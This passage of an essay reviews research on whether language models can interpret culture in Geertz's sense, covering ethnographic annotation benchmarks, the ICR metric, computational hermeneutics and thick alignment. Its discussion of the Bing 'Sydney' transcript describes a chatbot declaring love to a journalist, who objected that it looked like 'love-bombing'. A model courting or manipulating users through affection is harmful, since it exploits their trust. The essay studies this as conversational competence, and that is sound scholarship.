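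*Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports a more philosophical objection by Pinell, who draws on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. For Gadamer, understanding happens when an interpreter's "horizon", the outlook that comes from living at a certain point in a tradition, meets the horizon of a text. Language is how people engage with their world and pass traditions on. A model has no body, community or history of its own, so on this view even its most fluent output is not language in the full sense.

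The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, and then starts replying in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Guilbeault and colleagues consider the question unsettled. For example, vision models still judge how similar colours are differently from people, but giving models data on the chemical composition of molecules has improved their predictions about smells.

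The octopus lacks knowledge of objects more than of conventions. It succeeded at small talk, which, like winking, is largely a matter of convention. If sharing a people's life means belonging to them, then requiring it of an interpreter would rule out Geertz, who was not Balinese. Living in Tihingan gave him a way to find out that he was wrong. He could put a guess to his landlord, or watch the next cockfight and see a man bet in a way he had not expected. A model that only processes text has no such check, though Balinese people could correct a model that talks with them, if they took the trouble.

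Without a check of this kind, a fluent interpretation can easily mislead. Geertz warned that coherence is weak evidence for an interpretation, and language models are very good at producing coherent text. Scholars, too, can write coherent accounts that are wrong. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses the Balinese cockfight to explain thick description, and describes owners betting equal sums when one bird is visibly outmatched. Geertz reported nearly the opposite, that owners took the greatest care to match their birds when the stakes were highest. The mistaken version still makes sense as an example of behaviour that looks irrational until one knows its social purpose, so only a reader who goes back to Geertz's account of the betting would notice the error.

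### Models compared with human readers

*Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models read ethnography. The study used 567 descriptions of rituals in 73 cultures from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropological writing. Half of the texts were longer than about 650 words. Seven models judged 115 features of each ritual, such as whether it was a funeral, whether people danced, and how emotionally aroused they became. For all but two features, a single expert's coding was the standard.

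DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B had the highest average F1, 0.41, when the researchers took each model's most frequent answer out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.37, and the two smallest models scored below 0.25. The best models scored above 0.60 on a ritual's purpose and on movements such as dancing, which are usually explicit in the texts. Scores fell below 0.30 for psychological discomfort, arousal and the general form of the ritual, which a reader has to infer. The models produced more false alarms on longer texts.

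This fits the view that models are better at the thin parts of a description than the thick ones. But the features that required inference often had several possible values, and any reader finds it harder to rate arousal from 0 to 5 than to say whether people danced. The researchers also gave the models short definitions without worked examples. Examples have improved models' coding in other studies, so the scores may understate what these models could do.

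Two people independently coded each text for six further features, which concerned people singing, dancing or moving in unison. Their kappa averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.92 for singing to 0.25 for miscellaneous movement. The models did worse where people disagreed, and Goodall and colleagues conclude that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on the models' performance. Six is a small number of features to base that conclusion on. Goodall and colleagues also treat a model's F1 of 0.79 on dancing as equal to the coders' kappa of 0.79, but the two statistics have different scales, so the match does not show that the model codes dancing as well as people do.

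The human coders rarely reported a feature that was absent but missed about half of those that were present, whereas most of the models reported too many features. The models also agreed with one another much less than the human coders did. The models' average kappa was 0.23, so switching models could produce quite different codings of the same ritual.

The task is the reverse of Geertz's work, since it turns thick descriptions into lists of traits. A model that does badly at it probably reads ethnography poorly, but doing well would not show that a model can write ethnography.

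Perez, Bhaduri and Chadha (2026) left the choice of categories open in *Simulating Meaning, Nevermore! Introducing ICR*. Their Inductive Conceptual Rating (ICR) starts with human analysts, who read a set of texts and agree on its main themes. A model summarises the same texts. The analysts then list the concepts in each summary and record which ones match. In one illustration, the analysts find four concepts in a text about climate change. The model's summary includes three of them, omits policy interventions, and wrongly adds that carbon taxes are universal. The omission and the false addition both lower the score, so the ICR is 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 0.6. Perez and colleagues say this means 60% of the model's concepts match the human ones, but three of its four concepts do, which is 75%.

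The researchers applied the method to survey answers about how people perceive work. The analysts and two models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Amazon's Nova Pro, each had to produce three themes with short summaries.

| Survey answers | Human analysts | Sonnet 3.5 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
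| 800 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Standard similarity measures concealed these differences. With 100 survey answers, Sonnet 3.5's summary had an F1 of 0.91 for textual similarity, higher than the human analysts' summary, but an ICR of only 0.35. Its wording was much like the source's, but it reported different concepts. This result shows a limit of the geometric approach, because such measures rely on vectors, and two texts can have similar vectors but different content.

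The claim that models improve with more data has less support. Sonnet 3.5 did best on the smallest set, and Nova Pro's scores rose and fell. A larger problem is that the human analysts' reading served as the correct one. Another team might choose a different three themes from the 800 answers, and its ICR against the first team could also be well below 1. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the models' shortfall is error rather than ordinary disagreement between interpreters. The models in both studies are also well behind today's best, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

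### Testing interpretation over several exchanges

If good interpreters can disagree, a test needs some way to score a model without a single correct reading. In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) look for one in hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, and describe three features of interpretation that any test must allow for. The first, situatedness, means that every reading comes from a particular time and place. An American in the nineteenth century, for example, read *Huckleberry Finn* differently from someone who reads it now. The second, plurality, means that several readings can be valid for different communities. The third, ambiguity, means that readings can conflict without any way to settle which is right. Resolving all the ambiguities in a poem would also make it duller.

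They call generative models "context machines" because the models choose each word by relating it to the context so far. They compare this with the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses each passage to revise their view of the whole book, then rereads the passage with that view in mind. The comparison is loose, because a model relates words to their context even when it is writing nonsense, while a reader in the circle has a definite guess about the book's meaning and may have to give it up when a passage doesn't fit.

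Kommers and colleagues conclude from this that tests should run over several exchanges, include people, and measure cultural context as well as the model's output. They did not build such a test, but they point to work that follows some of these principles. One study of human-like behaviour in chatbots found that signs of relationship-building appeared only after several turns. A benchmark of cultural expectations used more than 10,000 human annotations.

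A test that follows all three principles could use the story of Cohen's sheep. Evaluators would ask a model to explain the seizure of the flock from Cohen's point of view and then from the French captain's. They would then tell it that the French had banned the trade pact and ask it to revise its account. People who know the region's history would judge whether the revision made sense. Several accounts could pass, but one in which the French accepted Cohen's claim would be wrong.

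*Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) closely reads one conversation with a chatbot, using the methods that linguistic anthropologists use for human talk. In 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose published a transcript of his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, in which the chatbot declared its love for him. Many readers took this for a malfunction. Jones and colleagues looked for communicative competence, the anthropologist Dell Hymes's term for the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the situation, and tried to avoid assumptions about what either party felt.

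Early on, Roose asked for the chatbot's code name. The reply was a refusal softened with an apology and a reason, as is usual among English speakers. Roose ignored many of the chatbot's questions. The declaration of love came after he had offered friendship and pressed for secrets at length, and it followed the words "Can I tell you a secret?", a common way of asking permission to change the subject. When he objected that this looked like "love-bombing", or showering someone with affection to manipulate them, the reply reused the structure of his sentence and included a new word, "love-learn". Jones and colleagues conclude that the model had learned many conventions of American conversation and could use them in new ways.

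This is closer to Geertz's method than any of the scores, because it explains what each remark did at that point in the conversation. It also weakens the claim that models stand wholly outside the life that gives symbols their use, since Roose took offence, apologised and asked for forgiveness, treating the chatbot's words as moves in a conversation. But one notorious transcript cannot show how often models manage this, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that, without being able to inspect the model's workings, they could only guess why it produced the declaration.

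They suggest extending the method to other languages and ways of speaking, but have not yet done so. Some languages require speakers to indicate how they know what they report. Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea prefer to talk at the same time, which a chat window with alternating turns does not allow. A model could be very polite by American standards and still be an awkward conversation partner for a Kaluli speaker.

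### Thick alignment

Schmer-Galunder applies Geertz's distinction to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. She takes the term "thick alignment" from Alondra Nelson and contrasts it with a thin kind, in which developers train systems on measurable stand-ins for values, such as people's stated preferences. In her view, thin alignment rests on the assumptions that behaviour reveals values in a form developers can quantify, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a precisely defined value is worth maximising.

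Her best example against these assumptions is the French sociologist Marcel Mauss's account of gift exchange. The recipient has to give something back, but only after a delay, because immediate repayment would turn the gift into a purchase. A record of who gave what to whom would show the exchange but not the reason for the delay. A system that rewarded people for reciprocating promptly would raise its score while destroying the custom.

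Schmer-Galunder describes her paper as a reorientation, not a roadmap. She wants affected communities to have more power over how AI developers interpret the communities' values, and wants to protect some parts of life from optimisation altogether. She gives no procedure for training or testing a model, so thick alignment is less developed than ICR, which at least has a formula and a first trial.

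Her proposal conflicts with the plan to make meaning legible, although both rely on Scott. Schmer-Galunder retells his account of German foresters who planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared away the undergrowth, which eventually ruined the soil and left the trees vulnerable to disease and storms. Kommers and colleagues would respond to such failures by giving institutions fuller descriptions of what they manage, whereas Schmer-Galunder would leave some things unmanaged. Kommers and colleagues recognise that a government able to interpret private writing on a large scale could use that ability to police people's thoughts. This danger grows as models become better interpreters. People may want to hide from the state what they would explain to a researcher, as the villagers of Tihingan did when they explained their bets to Geertz but hid them from the police.
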